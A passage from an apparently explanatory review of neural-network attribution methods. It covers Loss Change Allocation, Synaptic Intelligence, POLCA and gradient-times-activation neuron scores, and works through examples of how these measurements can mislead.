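In the example, the three gradients are 1, 0.05 and −0.9. Their weighted average is 0.05, and 0.05 × (−1.9) = −0.095, the exact answer. The fourth-order Runge-Kutta method uses the same weights, and Lan and colleagues mostly call the rule by that name. Where the error was still too large, they halved the step and applied the rule to each half, repeating until the error was below 0.001 per step and below 1 percent over the whole run.

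They tested both versions on networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST collection) or small photographs (CIFAR-10). Some runs used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight against its mini-batch gradient. These runs usually added momentum, so each step also included a fading sum of earlier gradients. Other runs used Adam, which also has momentum and scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. The last column of the table gives the average number of steps between changes in a weight's direction.

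| Network and images | Optimizer | First-order sum overstates the fall in loss by | Error after correction | Steps between reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | SGD, no momentum | 4,250% | 0.27% | 3.5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | SGD | 171% | 0.001% | 13.6 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Adam | 75% | 0.004% | 12.7 |
| LeNet, MNIST | SGD | 275% | 0.02% | 10.3 |
| LeNet, MNIST | Adam | 499% | 0.03% | 16.9 |
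| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 1,190% | 0.03% | 6.7 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 924% | 0.05% | 6.8 |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 1,372% | 0.14% | 7.1 |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 973% | 0.07% | 6.8 |

For ResNet-20 with SGD, the first-order sum is almost 13 times the real fall in loss. The errors all go in the same direction because the loss tends to curve upward along the steps, so the gradient at the start of a step overstates the fall. Over thousands of steps, these errors accumulate instead of canceling. Consistent with this explanation, the overstatement is above 900 percent in the five runs where weights reverse direction every three to seven steps, and below 500 percent in the four where they reverse every ten steps or more.

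The inflation probably also differs between weights. To second order, it grows with the curvature and with the square of the movement, so a weight that oscillates across a steep valley gets more false credit than one that moves slowly down a gentle slope. A first-order LCA can therefore misrank the weights as well as get the total wrong.

### How the learning divides among weights and layers

Using the corrected shares, Lan and colleagues counted how many weights helped at each step, excluding those with a share of exactly zero. On average, between 50.2 and 57.8 percent helped across the nine kinds of run, and no more than 51.1 percent did in the photograph networks. The helpful weights also changed from step to step, with most weights helping in about half of the steps and hurting in the other half. A weight that swings across a valley in the loss helps as it moves down one side and hurts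 as it moves up the other.

The fall in loss is therefore the small amount left after most of the shares cancel out. The shares also have heavy tails, with the extremes contributing about three times as much as they would under a normal distribution. So knowing which weights helped at one step reveals little about learning, and the shares are useful only when summed over many steps.

Summing the allocations over a whole run and over each layer showed that in ResNet-20 trained with SGD, the first and last layers hurt overall across ten repeated runs (p < 10⁻⁴ for both), while every other layer helped. Lan and colleagues then froze each of these two layers at its random starting weights. Freezing the last layer improved the final training loss, but freezing the first did not, because the neighboring layers then helped less. In AllCNN, where the last layer also hurt, freezing it made the loss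 worse.

A share measures how much a weight's movement changed the loss, given how all the other weights moved. These experiments show that it can't be read as the effect of stopping that weight from moving, because freezing one layer changes how the weights in the other layers move.

Lan and colleagues propose that timing explains why the last layer's total is positive, meaning that its changes raise the loss. With the usual momentum of 0.9, an update uses gradients that are nine steps old on average. They shortened this delay for the last layer alone, one step at a time, until it was zero. The layer's total fell almost linearly from positive to negative, while other layers began to raise the loss. A positive total may therefore mean only that a layer responds later than its neighbors.

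### From digit classes to domains

Because the training loss is an average over examples of all the digits, Lan and colleagues could also split each layer's share by digit class. For every class and layer in the fully connected MNIST network, they marked the 20 steps with the strongest peaks in the layer's contribution to lowering that class's loss. The peaks of all three layers fell on the same step 9.4 times on average. When they randomly shifted each layer's peaks by up to two steps in either direction, the average was 0.4 (p < 0.001). A weight's movement is the same for every class, so differences between classes must come from the gradients. But the gradients alone peaked in a visibly different pattern, so the coinciding peaks depend on gradient and movement together.

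Splitting the loss by digit is already a split by domain. Nothing in the derivation restricts the gradient to the loss that the optimizer is minimizing. For any domain D with its own set of test examples,

change in D's loss from one weight ≈ (gradient of D's loss for that weight) × (new value − old value)

and the sum over all weights and steps approximates D's loss at the end minus D's loss at the start. Say a training step raises one weight by 0.01. If the gradient is −2 for the loss on language examples and +0.5 for the loss on physical-reasoning examples, the movement changes the language loss by −0.02 and the physical-reasoning loss by +0.005. The same movement helped one domain and hurt the other. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026), on selecting training data, uses the same division of roles, with the target objective supplying the gradients and the training objective determining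 the path.

One can compute the domain total exactly without LCA by running the network on D's examples at two points in training and subtracting the losses. The difference shows whether the network has improved on those examples. LCA is useful for finding where in the network the improvement took place.

A neuron's share of the change in loss is the sum of the shares of its weights and its bias, the constant added to its input. In a transformer's feed-forward block, every weight in the two weight matrices leads into or out of exactly one neuron. Each neuron in Pythia-410M has 1,024 incoming and 1,024 outgoing weights. The neurons' shares won't add up to the whole change because the rest of the weights are in the attention layers and the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for the tokens.

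Lan and colleagues did something similar for the neurons of their image networks. They counted a neuron as specialized if one, two or three classes accounted for more than 80 percent of its total help. In the first layer of the MNIST network, one neuron had learned mainly for the digit 0, and another for 0 and 8. This method directly measures which neurons changed in ways that served a class, which removal and swapping do not.

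### A domain's loss in a language model

Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, applied the domain formula to language models, but divided the result among the components of each update rather than among weights. They trained Pythia-410M and two other small models for 600 steps to classify sentiment with a one-token answer, then for 128 steps to classify news stories by topic. Throughout the second task, they multiplied the gradient of the first task's loss by the actual movement of the weights. They split that movement into a part due to the current gradient and a part due to the earlier gradients in Adam's momentum.

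They also separated two ways in which the loss on the old task can change:

−log p(correct answer) = −log p(correct answer, given that the output is one of the old answers) − log p(any of the old answers)

They call the first term confusion and the second leakage. The two can move in opposite directions. If a model gives the old answers a combined probability of 0.9, and the correct answer's share of that is two-thirds, the loss is 0.51. If the combined probability then falls to 0.3 while the correct answer's share rises to 80 percent, the loss rises to 1.43, even though the model is better at telling the answers apart. Leakage rose in all 18 of Ruscio and colleagues' training runs, and confusion fell in 16 of them.

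In any measurement by domain, a model's loss could fall without progress in that domain's reasoning. On physical-reasoning questions, for example, the model may have learned which words are plausible answers without getting any better at choosing among them. Computing the gradients from the confusion term alone would exclude that improvement.

The leakage figures below are in natural-log units, summed over the 128 steps on 32 test texts. The second task either had its own answer labels or shared the first task's labels.

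| Run | Share of history | Share of current gradient | First-order total | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, separate labels | +11.183 | −2.709 | +8.474 | +10.536 |
| Pythia-410M, separate labels | +4.591 | −0.675 | +3.916 | +4.540 |
| Pythia-410M, shared labels, seed 51 | +0.176 | −0.225 | −0.049 | +0.084 |
| Pythia-410M, shared labels, seed 52 | +0.667 | −1.131 | −0.464 | +0.136 |

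In all 13 runs that Ruscio and colleagues analyzed this way, the stored history increased leakage and the current gradient reduced it. To support this association, they reset the history at chosen steps while keeping the size of the next update the same, and this changed how well the model retained the old task.

The first-order total accounts for 80 and 86 percent of the actual change in the two runs with large changes. It is far more accurate here than in the image networks, perhaps because fine-tuning takes small steps. In the two runs with small changes, the estimate shows leakage falling when it actually rose. The true change is above the estimate in all four cases, as it would be if the loss curved upward, though the gap also includes numerical error. For a domain that a model is barely learning, the first-order formula could easily indicate progress where there is none. Ruscio and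 colleagues report the gap next to the estimates, so readers can spot such cases.

### The forerunner and its mini-batch bias

Two years before LCA, Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, derived the same path integral for a practical purpose. Networks that learn one task after another tend to lose the earlier ones, so Zenke and colleagues wanted to identify the weights that had mattered for a task and then hold them in place. They kept a running sum of gradient times movement for each weight, with the sign reversed so that helping counts as positive. At the end of the task they converted it into an importance:

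importance = credit for the fall in loss / (distance moved² + a small constant)

Training on the next task added a penalty for each weight, equal to the weight's importance times the square of how far it moved during that task. A weight that had earlier lowered the loss a lot while moving only a little was therefore penalized heavily for moving again.

Synaptic Intelligence needs little extra computation because it uses the mini-batch gradient that training already computes. Zenke and colleagues noted that this typically makes the credit too large. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, explained why and measured the effect. The same mini-batch supplies both the gradient and the movement, so its random error enters the product twice. If the true gradient is 0.1 and the sampling error is +0.2 or −0.2 with equal chance, the measured gradient is 0.3 or −0.1.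 With a learning rate of 1, the movement is the same number with its sign reversed, so the credit is 0.09 or 0.01. The average is 0.05, whereas the true credit is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A weight with a true gradient of zero would still receive an average credit of 0.04 per step.

Benzing found that on a sequence of digit tasks the bias was five to six times as large as the unbiased part. Taking the gradient from a second, independent mini-batch removes the bias, because the two sampling errors average out. The resulting sum was almost identical to the one computed from the full training set, and Benzing proposed it as a way to compute LCA with less computation. The sum still overstated the fall in loss, because a second batch does not correct the error from curvature.

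Removing the bias made Synaptic Intelligence worse at preventing forgetting. Average accuracy fell from 97.2 to 96.3 percent on the digit tasks and from 74.4 to 72.5 percent on a sequence of photograph tasks. A version that used only the bias, multiplying the movements by pure sampling noise, scored 97.2 and 75.1 percent. Benzing argues that the bias helps because the noise term approximates the square root of the Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive a network's predictions are to each weight. So the method protects sensitive weights, and its success is not evidence that the running sums correctly identify which weights were responsible for the learning.

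Synaptic Intelligence is still in use. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) describes it as a first-order estimate of each weight's contribution along the optimization path, and notes that a weight's movement can reflect every term in the training objective as well as gradient clipping, which limits the size of gradients. This also applies to LCA, because a weight may move for reasons unrelated to the loss under study.

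The domain-specific form mostly avoids the mini-batch bias. Its gradient comes from a separate set of test examples, so the sampling error in the update is independent of the error in the gradient. The bias would return only if an experimenter computed the domain's gradient from the same training batch that produced the update.

### Directions instead of single weights

A skill may depend on many weights moving together, and each single weight may serve several skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore changed LCA in two main respects. They split the loss change among directions in the space of weights, each a fixed pattern of joint movement, and they did so for every token separately. They call the method Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation, or POLCA. For token x and direction b, the first-order term is

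(gradient of x's loss along b) × (movement of the weights along b)

For example, if two weights each increase by 0.02 in a training step and have gradients of −2 and −1, LCA assigns them loss changes of −0.04 and −0.02. POLCA with the directions "both up" and "one up, the other down" assigns the whole −0.06 to the first direction, because the weights did not move along the second.

Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions in which the loss curved most sharply at successive points in training, and discarded those along which the average loss did not fall. They added a second-order term because of the sharp curvature. For each direction, they grouped tokens whose losses fell at similar times, assuming that these tokens require the same skill.

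They first tried this on a task whose skills they knew in advance. A three-layer transformer with about 9 million parameters learned to add pairs of three-digit numbers. Each output digit is one skill, and carrying a 1 from the column to the right is another. Loss curves alone separate the digits but not the carries. The table shows the largest proportion of carry tokens in any group and the fraction of groups with a hidden breakthrough. A group has a hidden breakthrough if its fastest acceleration came after step 1,000, when the overall loss had flattened.

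| What the tokens were grouped by | Purest carry group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.514 | 0 |
| LCA on single weights | 0.792 | 0.019 |
| POLCA, random directions | 0.902 | 0.031 |
| POLCA, first-order term only | 0.948 | 0.307 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.355 |

The comparison favors POLCA more than the scores show. For LCA, Kangaslahti and colleagues used only the 50 largest weights at the end of training, out of more than 9 million, so the test is weak evidence about LCA summed over neurons or layers. The decomposed methods also had up to 50 chances to produce a pure group, one for each weight or direction, while grouping by loss had only one. Random directions reached a purity of 0.902, so part of the gain comes from having many directions to choose from. However, random directions rarely revealed late breakthroughs, and choosing sharply curved directions clearly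 helped there.

Adding the second-order term changed little, which is consistent with the enormous first-order errors in LCA's totals. Grouping depends only on the curves' shape and timing, so a curve that is too large throughout will still fall in the right group.

The second experiment used English Wikipedia and a model with 40 million parameters. Of the 30 directions, 26 passed the filter, and 22 of these had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained tokens where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction had two opposing groups. When the loss fell for noun phrases in apposition (phrases that rename the noun before them), it rose for similar-looking phrases such as items in a list, and vice versa.

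These results show that a language model's loss curve can be smooth even when separate improvements happen at different times. They can't establish whether a model learns grammar before other abilities, because Kangaslahti and colleagues labeled groups by the parts of speech of four consecutive tokens. Any skill without a part-of-speech pattern would have gone unlabeled, and Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that the directions they discarded probably contain some of these skills.

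Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, also works with joint movements, but takes the directions from the recorded updates and tracks changes in the model's outputs instead of its loss. In small transformers, the number of directions that accounted for the change depended on the task: about 4 for copying a token, 11 for finding what had followed an earlier occurrence of a token, and 13 for memorizing random labels. For a small network that learned a sine curve, ten directions reproduced the accumulated change in output almost perfectly over the first 20,000 passes through the data. The reconstruction got progressively worse when Honarvar fixed each direction's effect at its starting value, because the effect of a given movement changes as the network learns. Gradients from one moment therefore can't replace gradients measured throughout training.

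Honarvar also ran a causal test. Suppressing the leading directions during training reduced accuracy on new examples of the second task, while suppressing control directions matched for size did not. This is stronger evidence than a share alone, because the frozen layers showed that a share may not predict the effect of an intervention.

### What the measurements cost

Most of LCA's computing time goes to calculating the gradient over the whole training set. If the set is N times the size of a mini-batch, each step takes roughly N times as long, and the midpoint gradient doubles the work. On four graphics processors, Lan and colleagues needed about 4 minutes for 880 steps of their smallest network (84,060 weights) and 270 to 280 minutes for 5,000 steps of AllCNN (1.4 million weights).

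The domain-specific form can take much less computation, because the gradient covers only the domain's test examples. If those examples fill ten mini-batches, each gradient takes about ten mini-batches' worth of computation, however large the training set is. Simpson's rule requires two new gradients per step and domain, one at the midpoint and one at the end, which is reused as the starting gradient of the next step. This makes the calculation possible for language models, whose training sets are otherwise too large, though it still multiplies the computation for the steps it covers.

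Storage is manageable if the experimenter adds up each neuron's shares during training. At four bytes per number, storing a separate share for each of Pythia-410M's weights would take about 1.6 gigabytes per step, while storing one number for each of its 98,304 neurons takes about 0.4 megabytes.

POLCA also has to find its directions, which requires repeatedly calculating curvature. Kangaslahti and colleagues name this and the need for closely spaced checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) as the two main obstacles to using the method on larger models. When checkpoints are far apart, as in public training runs, one can integrate along the straight line between neighboring checkpoints, as Honarvar does for the 70-million-parameter Pythia. With enough points on each line, the shares add up to the actual change in loss, but they may differ from the shares along the path that training took.

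## How a task's total score moves as the task is learned

Removal scores take less compute to track during training than Loss Change Allocation, which requires gradients throughout. Li and Li tracked the total removal scores for whole domains from step to step. The language total fell from −0.29 to −1.77, while the totals for physical reasoning and theory of mind stayed within 0.05 of zero. They inferred that the model was learning only language, but this follows only if a total moves away from zero as a network learns a task and stays there once the network has mastered it. The two-neuron network from the first section is simple enough to test this condition.

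### The weights behind a score

Suppose a neuron passes its activation a to the next layer through outgoing weights v₁, v₂ and so on. Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the gradients of the loss for the numbers that these weights feed. The chain rule gives

g = v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + …

gradient for v₁ = a × d₁, gradient for v₂ = a × d₂, …

Multiplying the first line by a and substituting the second gives

g × a = v₁ × (gradient for v₁) + v₂ × (gradient for v₂) + …

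For any activation function, a neuron's gradient-times-activation score equals the sum of its outgoing weights, each multiplied by its own gradient. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, derived this as a step toward a stronger result. If the neuron uses ReLU, its incoming weights and bias, each multiplied by its own gradient, add up to the same number. They call this conservation of synaptic saliency. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, trace it to a symmetry: doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Pythia's neurons use a smoother function, GELU, so only the equality for outgoing weights is exact for them.

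The first section used this identity to contrast the score, which covers each weight's whole distance from zero, with LCA, which covers only its latest movement. The score can therefore be nonzero when LCA is zero. Suppose a network trains equally on tasks A and B, and a neuron has one outgoing weight of 1, whose gradient is −0.2 on A and +0.2 on B. The average gradient is zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the weight where it is. The neuron scores −0.2 on A and +0.2 on B at every step, while its LCA share is zero on both.

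Conversely, a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero has a score of zero even if it is learning. If the weight's gradient is −0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight moves by 0.02 and its first-order LCA share is −0.004.

### The total as a function of the margin

Now take a whole layer and multiply all its activations by a common factor s. Assume that everything above the layer is linear or ReLU, with no biases or normalization, and that no connection bypasses the layer. Every raw output score, or logit, is then also multiplied by s. The rate at which the loss changes with s, measured at s = 1, must be the same whether we compute it at the layer or at the output:

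sum of g × a over the layer = sum of (logit × gradient for that logit) over the possible tokens

Tanaka and colleagues prove the corresponding result for weights and leave the loss function open. For the next-token loss, the rest is a short calculation. The gradient for a logit is the probability of its token, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. The layer's total is therefore

(average logit, weighted by probability) − (logit of the correct token)

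With only two possible answers and a margin m between the right and the wrong one, this becomes

layer total = −m / (1 + e^m)

| Margin | Probability of right answer | Loss | Layer total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | +1.762 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 | −0.189 |
| 1.28 | 0.782 | 0.245 | −0.278 |
| 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.079 | −0.190 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | −0.015 |

The loss falls steadily down the table, but the total reaches its lowest point at a margin of about 1.28 and then rises back toward zero. A total near zero can therefore mean either that the network is guessing or that it has mastered the task. Intermediate totals are ambiguous too: a total of −0.19 occurs at a loss of 0.47 and again at 0.08.

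The derivation also shows that more confidence would lower the loss when the total is negative and raise it when the total is positive. More confidence here means multiplying all the logits by a factor above 1, which leaves the network's top answer unchanged. The total is most negative when the network is correct but not very confident.

The turning point is different for language models because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose there are 50,000 tokens, and the correct one's logit is higher than the others by m, with the others all tied. When m is zero, the loss is 10.8. As m grows, the total falls to about −7.8, then starts to rise once the correct token's probability reaches about 11 percent, where the loss is 2.2. A falling total can therefore be a reasonable sign of a falling loss early in training.

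A change in the total score still doesn't show that the model is learning what the task is meant to test. If the model raises the logits of both the right and the wrong answer to a physics question to 8 above those of the remaining tokens, each answer has a probability of 5.3 percent and the total is −7.1. In Ruscio and colleagues' terms, leakage has fallen but confusion has not.

These figures are for one layer. Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017) prove in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* that, for ReLU networks without biases, each layer's weights multiplied by their gradients add up to the network's output. Under the same assumptions, the repeated counting described in the first section is exact, so 24 hidden layers would have a combined total 24 times the one in the table for the same loss.

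Biases break the equality. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) uses the function max(a − 1, 0) to show how the score can overshoot. When the activation a is 1.1, the output is 0.1, but gradient times activation is 1.1. Many transformers have biases, and transformers also have attention, normalization and connections that bypass every layer. The table is therefore a counterexample to a general inference, but it can't be used to predict the totals of a model like Pythia.

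The return to zero is more general than the rest of the curve. With two answers, the gradient of the loss with respect to any neuron's activation is minus the probability of the wrong answer times the gradient of the margin. As that probability approaches zero, every neuron's score shrinks in any architecture, unless the gradients of the margin grow just as fast.

### Scaling up the two neurons

The two-neuron network from the first section shows how individual scores change as the task is learned. Its activations there were 0.2 and 0.1, for a margin of 0.3. Multiplying them by 10 and then by 20 increases the probability the network assigns to the right answer. As before, the effect of removing neurons is the loss with them minus the loss without them.

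| Activations | Loss | Score of neuron 1 | Effect of removing neuron 1 | Total score | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.554 | −0.085 | −0.090 | −0.128 | −0.139 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.049 | −0.095 | −0.265 | −0.142 | −0.645 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.002 | −0.010 | −0.124 | −0.015 | −0.691 |

Between the first two rows, the loss falls by more than 90%, while the total score hardly changes. In the last row, neuron 1's score is less than a tenth of the true effect of removing it. This is because the loss curve is almost flat at the current margin, and the score is calculated as if it stayed flat while the neuron's activation fell to zero. The true effect of removing neuron 1 also shrinks in the last row, because neuron 2 alone now gives a margin of 2. But the network depends more and more on the two neurons together, even as their total score falls almost to zero.

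One remedy is to differentiate the margin instead of the loss. In this network the margin's slope is always 1, so neuron 1 scores 0.2, 2 and 4 in the three rows. The total equals the margin, so it keeps growing as long as the network becomes more certain. Li and Li use a logit difference for the rankings from which they compute overlap between tasks, so the flattening of the loss doesn't affect those rankings, but it does affect their loss decomposition.

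Dhamdhere and colleagues also used raw output scores when they compared gradient times activation with real removals in an image network. For each of 100 photographs, they removed the ten highest-ranked filters one at a time. The method's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the resulting drop. That is a good result, but it is weak evidence about scores based on the loss of a mastered task, where the softmax causes most of the flattening. Dhamdhere and colleagues add that removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient, which favors the method.

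Integrated gradients are another remedy if all the layer's activations move to zero together, instead of one at a time as before. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes their completeness property, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at the two ends of the path. For activations of 4 and 2, neuron 1 receives −0.460 and neuron 2 receives −0.230. Before rounding, these add up to the effect of removing both neurons, which is −0.691 to three decimal places.

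In a network without biases or connections that bypass the layer, zeroing a layer makes all the logits zero, so the loss equals the logarithm of the number of possible tokens. The integrated total is the current loss minus this constant, so it falls exactly when the loss falls. In a transformer, the loss with the layer zeroed also changes during training, so the integrated total can fall because that loss has risen.

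Dhamdhere and colleagues' method, conductance, scores hidden units by integrating along the line from a blank input to the actual one. Its scores correlated less strongly with the effects of removing single units than gradient times activation did, at 0.79. But when they used each method to choose five filters and trained classifiers on only those, conductance gave 69 percent accuracy and gradient times activation gave 57 percent. With 20 filters, the accuracies were 88 and 84 percent. A method can therefore be worse at predicting the effects of single removals but better at finding units that identify a class. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices such as the reference value and the path, and that studies should report these choices.

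### Layer normalization

For each token, a transformer adds the output of every layer to a running sum, a list of numbers called the residual stream. A final layer normalization subtracts the list's mean and divides by its standard deviation before the model computes its logits. Doubling every number in the list doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, so the normalized list and the loss stay the same.

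Kunin and colleagues explain that if multiplying a set of numbers by a common factor doesn't change the loss, the numbers times their gradients must add up to zero. The last residual stream is the sum of what the token embeddings, attention layers, neurons and biases have added to it. Each component's direct contribution to the loss is calculated as the numbers it added times the gradients at the final stream. These contributions would therefore cancel exactly if not for a tiny constant, ε, that most implementations add to the variance. According to *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022), the total before the normalization is ε / (variance + ε) times the total after it. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, the total before is about 1/100,000 of the total after.

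In a simple example of the cancellation, normalization only divides the stream by its length, and the margin is 5 times the first normalized number. Component A adds (3, 0) to the stream and component B adds (0, 4), so the stream is (3, 4) and its length is 5. The margin is 5 × 3/5 = 3, which gives the right answer a probability of 95 percent.

The gradient of the margin is 0.64 for the first number and −0.48 for the second. A scores 3 × 0.64 = 1.92 and B scores 4 × −0.48 = −1.92. Multiplying these by the loss's slope of −0.047 gives loss scores of −0.091 and +0.091. B favors neither answer, but it appears harmful because it lengthens the stream and so reduces A's contribution. The two scores sum to zero, as they would at any other margin.

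The same argument applies to the full scores, which include every indirect route, in models that normalize the input to each attention and feed-forward block, as Pythia does. Multiplying everything that the embeddings and layers add to the stream by the same factor scales every stream by that factor, but each normalization cancels it, so the loss is unchanged. The scores of everything added to the stream must therefore sum to zero over all tokens and layers, again ignoring ε.

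The total over the feed-forward neurons is therefore equal and opposite to the total over the rest of the network. If it is −1, the embeddings, attention layers and biases together total +1. Like a single neuron's score, it can become more negative with no change in the loss, in this case because the neurons have taken over part of the computation from attention. Neurons that contribute nothing to a choice can also look harmful because other components contribute a lot. We can still compare a neuron with an attention head on the same task, since both scores estimate the effect of removing something from the same network. But neither score measures how much the component supports the right answer on its own, because both include its effect on how the other components' contributions are scaled.

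Ali and colleagues fix this by treating the divisor as a constant during the backward pass, as the relevance-based gradients described earlier do. In the example, A then has a margin score of 3 and B has a score of zero, which add up to the actual margin. The corresponding loss total is −0.142, so the fix restores the curve in the margin table, including its return to zero. However, the scores now measure each component's share of the output rather than the effect of removing it. B scores zero, but removing it would raise the margin from 3 to 5.

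Ali and colleagues tested the unrepaired method on input tokens instead of neurons, comparing the sum of the scores with the network's output in two transformers. In one, trained on images of digits, the sum and the output were almost anticorrelated. When the researchers held both the divisor and the attention weights constant, the sum followed the output closely.

The effect on token rankings was smaller. A test on sentences from film reviews started from placeholder tokens, restored the real ones from the highest-scoring down, and averaged the probability of the correct class along the way. The average was 0.664 for random order, 0.847 for the ordinary score, and 0.907 for the score with the constant divisor. Holding the attention weights constant too raised it only to 0.908.

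### Cancellation within a total

Normalization makes totals balance across components, but scores also cancel within the feed-forward layers. If the scores of Pythia-410M's 98,304 neurons on a task were independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.0005, their absolute values would add up to about 39, while the signed total would typically be about 0.16 above or below zero. Training could make many of these neurons much more helpful and many others much more harmful while barely changing the total. Scores can cancel again in a domain total, since one task at −0.5 and another at +0.5 average to zero.

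The loss change allocation (LCA) shares that Lan and colleagues measured also partly cancel when added together, but their sum is the actual change in loss, which is not true of removal scores.

A two-word example shows why totals can cancel almost completely on text like the training data. Suppose a prompt continues with word A 78.2 percent of the time and with word B the rest of the time, and a network has learned exactly these probabilities. Its margin in favor of A is 1.28. In the simple network from the margin table, the total is −0.278 when A follows and +1.00 when B follows. Weighted by how often each word occurs, these totals average to zero.

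When a network's predicted probabilities match the real frequencies of the next token after a prompt, every neuron's average score for that prompt is zero, in any architecture. The loss gradient at each logit is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if that token actually comes next, so it averages to zero. Each neuron's gradient is a weighted sum of these logit gradients, with weights fixed by the prompt, so the neuron's score averages to zero too. An untrained network can also have a total score near zero because its logits are all near zero, even if their average gradients are not.

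Unlike ordinary text, a test task always counts the same answer as correct. If a grammar task accepts only the grammatical continuation, a well-trained model that leaves some probability for errors may keep a negative total score. The size of that total depends partly on how the experimenter chose the examples, so a comparison between a language task and a physics task is hard to interpret, even within one model.

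Adding up the negative and positive scores separately would reveal some of this cancellation. The two sums alone would not measure learning, because both are nonzero in a network with random weights. An experimenter would have to compare each sum with its value before training and check the change against the loss on the same examples.

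## Neuron sets for tasks, languages and legal reasoning

The scores can rank neurons for a task even when their total over all neurons is hard to interpret. Several studies call the top-ranked neurons the task's neurons, then test that label by switching them off. How to interpret the result depends heavily on what the researchers compare it with and on how the model fails.

### Task-specific neurons in 2024

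Leng and Xiong ranked the feed-forward neurons of Llama 2 and Bloom, two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, on 12 tasks. Six tasks required a label, such as whether a review is positive, and six required written text, such as a summary. For each task, they selected the 10 percent of neurons with the largest absolute g × a. In one experiment, they set these neurons to zero in a model already fine-tuned on a mix of tasks. In another, they started from the original model and trained only the selected neurons. The table gives the averages for Llama 2. Rouge-L measures how closely a text matches the wording of a reference text.

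| Condition | Label tasks (accuracy, %) | Text tasks (Rouge-L) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, all neurons on | 87.7 | 45.6 |
| Random 10% set to zero | 84.8 | 42.3 |
| Task's own 10% set to zero | 76.0 | 32.0 |
| Original model | 53.3 | 19.8 |
| Only a random 10% trained | 54.8 | 22.5 |
| Only the task's own 10% trained | 83.2 | 37.0 |

Bloom showed the same pattern. The random sets rule out that switching off any 10 percent of neurons would have the same effect, but the selected neurons might still matter equally for every task. Leng and Xiong therefore tested each set on the other tasks of the same type and found that switching off a task's neurons hurt that task most. This is good evidence of relative specialization, although the model keeps most of its accuracy on the label tasks without those neurons.

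The training result is weaker evidence than the large gap suggests. A neuron's score is the sum of each outgoing weight times its gradient, so neurons with large scores tend to have weights with steep gradients. Training lowers the loss fastest by changing such weights. The selected neurons would therefore have an advantage in training even if they had done nothing useful for the task beforehand.

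Leng and Xiong also argue that tasks with more neurons in common generalize better to each other. To measure overlap, they pool the neuron sets of three tasks on each side, then divide the number of neurons in both pools by the number in either. Pools of the same type of task overlapped by 21 to 22 percent, and pools of different types by 12 to 13 percent. If every task's 10 percent were an independent random draw, each pool would contain 27.1 percent of the neurons, and two pools would overlap by 15.7 percent. The chance level is lower if tasks within a pool share neurons, because the pools are then smaller. Without the pool sizes, one can't tell whether label and text tasks have more neurons in common than expected by chance.

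A further experiment varied the overlap while always training 10 percent of the neurons. After training on three label tasks, the model's accuracy on three others was 80.2 percent at 10 percent overlap and 82.2 percent at full overlap. The original model averaged about 52 percent on the same test tasks, so nearly all of the improvement was already present at 10 percent overlap.

Leng and Xiong also used the sets to train Llama 2 on four tasks in sequence. The model's average accuracy afterwards was 71.3 percent when they updated only the neurons for each new task, compared with 47.1 percent when they updated all the weights. They didn't test random sets of the same size, so some of the benefit may come from changing fewer weights.

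### Why the remainder does not vanish

Leng and Xiong took their criterion and its derivation from work on machine translation, including *Importance-based neuron allocation for multilingual neural machine translation* (2021) by Xie and colleagues. In their appendix, Leng and Xiong drop the remainder, arguing that the second and higher derivatives of the activation function tend to be zero.

Even if this were true, it would not make the loss linear in a neuron's output. The output is the value after the neuron's own activation function, so that function does not affect how the loss responds to it. The response depends on everything that comes later: attention, normalization, later layers' activation functions, and the conversion of logits into a loss.

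The last step alone is enough to refute the argument. Suppose a neuron adds its activation times v₁ to the first token's logit, its activation times v₂ to the second's, and so on, with no activation function afterwards. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the model's probabilities for the tokens, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the activation is

(p₁v₁² + p₂v₂² + …) − (p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …)²

This is the variance of the neuron's output weights under the model's predictions. It is zero only if the neuron adds the same amount to the logit of every token with nonzero probability, which leaves the prediction unchanged, or if the model gives one token all the probability. The two-neuron network has no activation function after its neurons, but the score in its scaled-up version was less than a tenth of the true effect.

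The premise is also doubtful because Llama 2 uses SiLU, whose second derivative is 0.5 at an input of zero and becomes small only for inputs far from zero. A smaller error is that the appendix expands the loss around an activation of zero, which requires the gradient at zero, but the method uses the gradient at the actual activation. These gradients are the same only if the loss is already linear.

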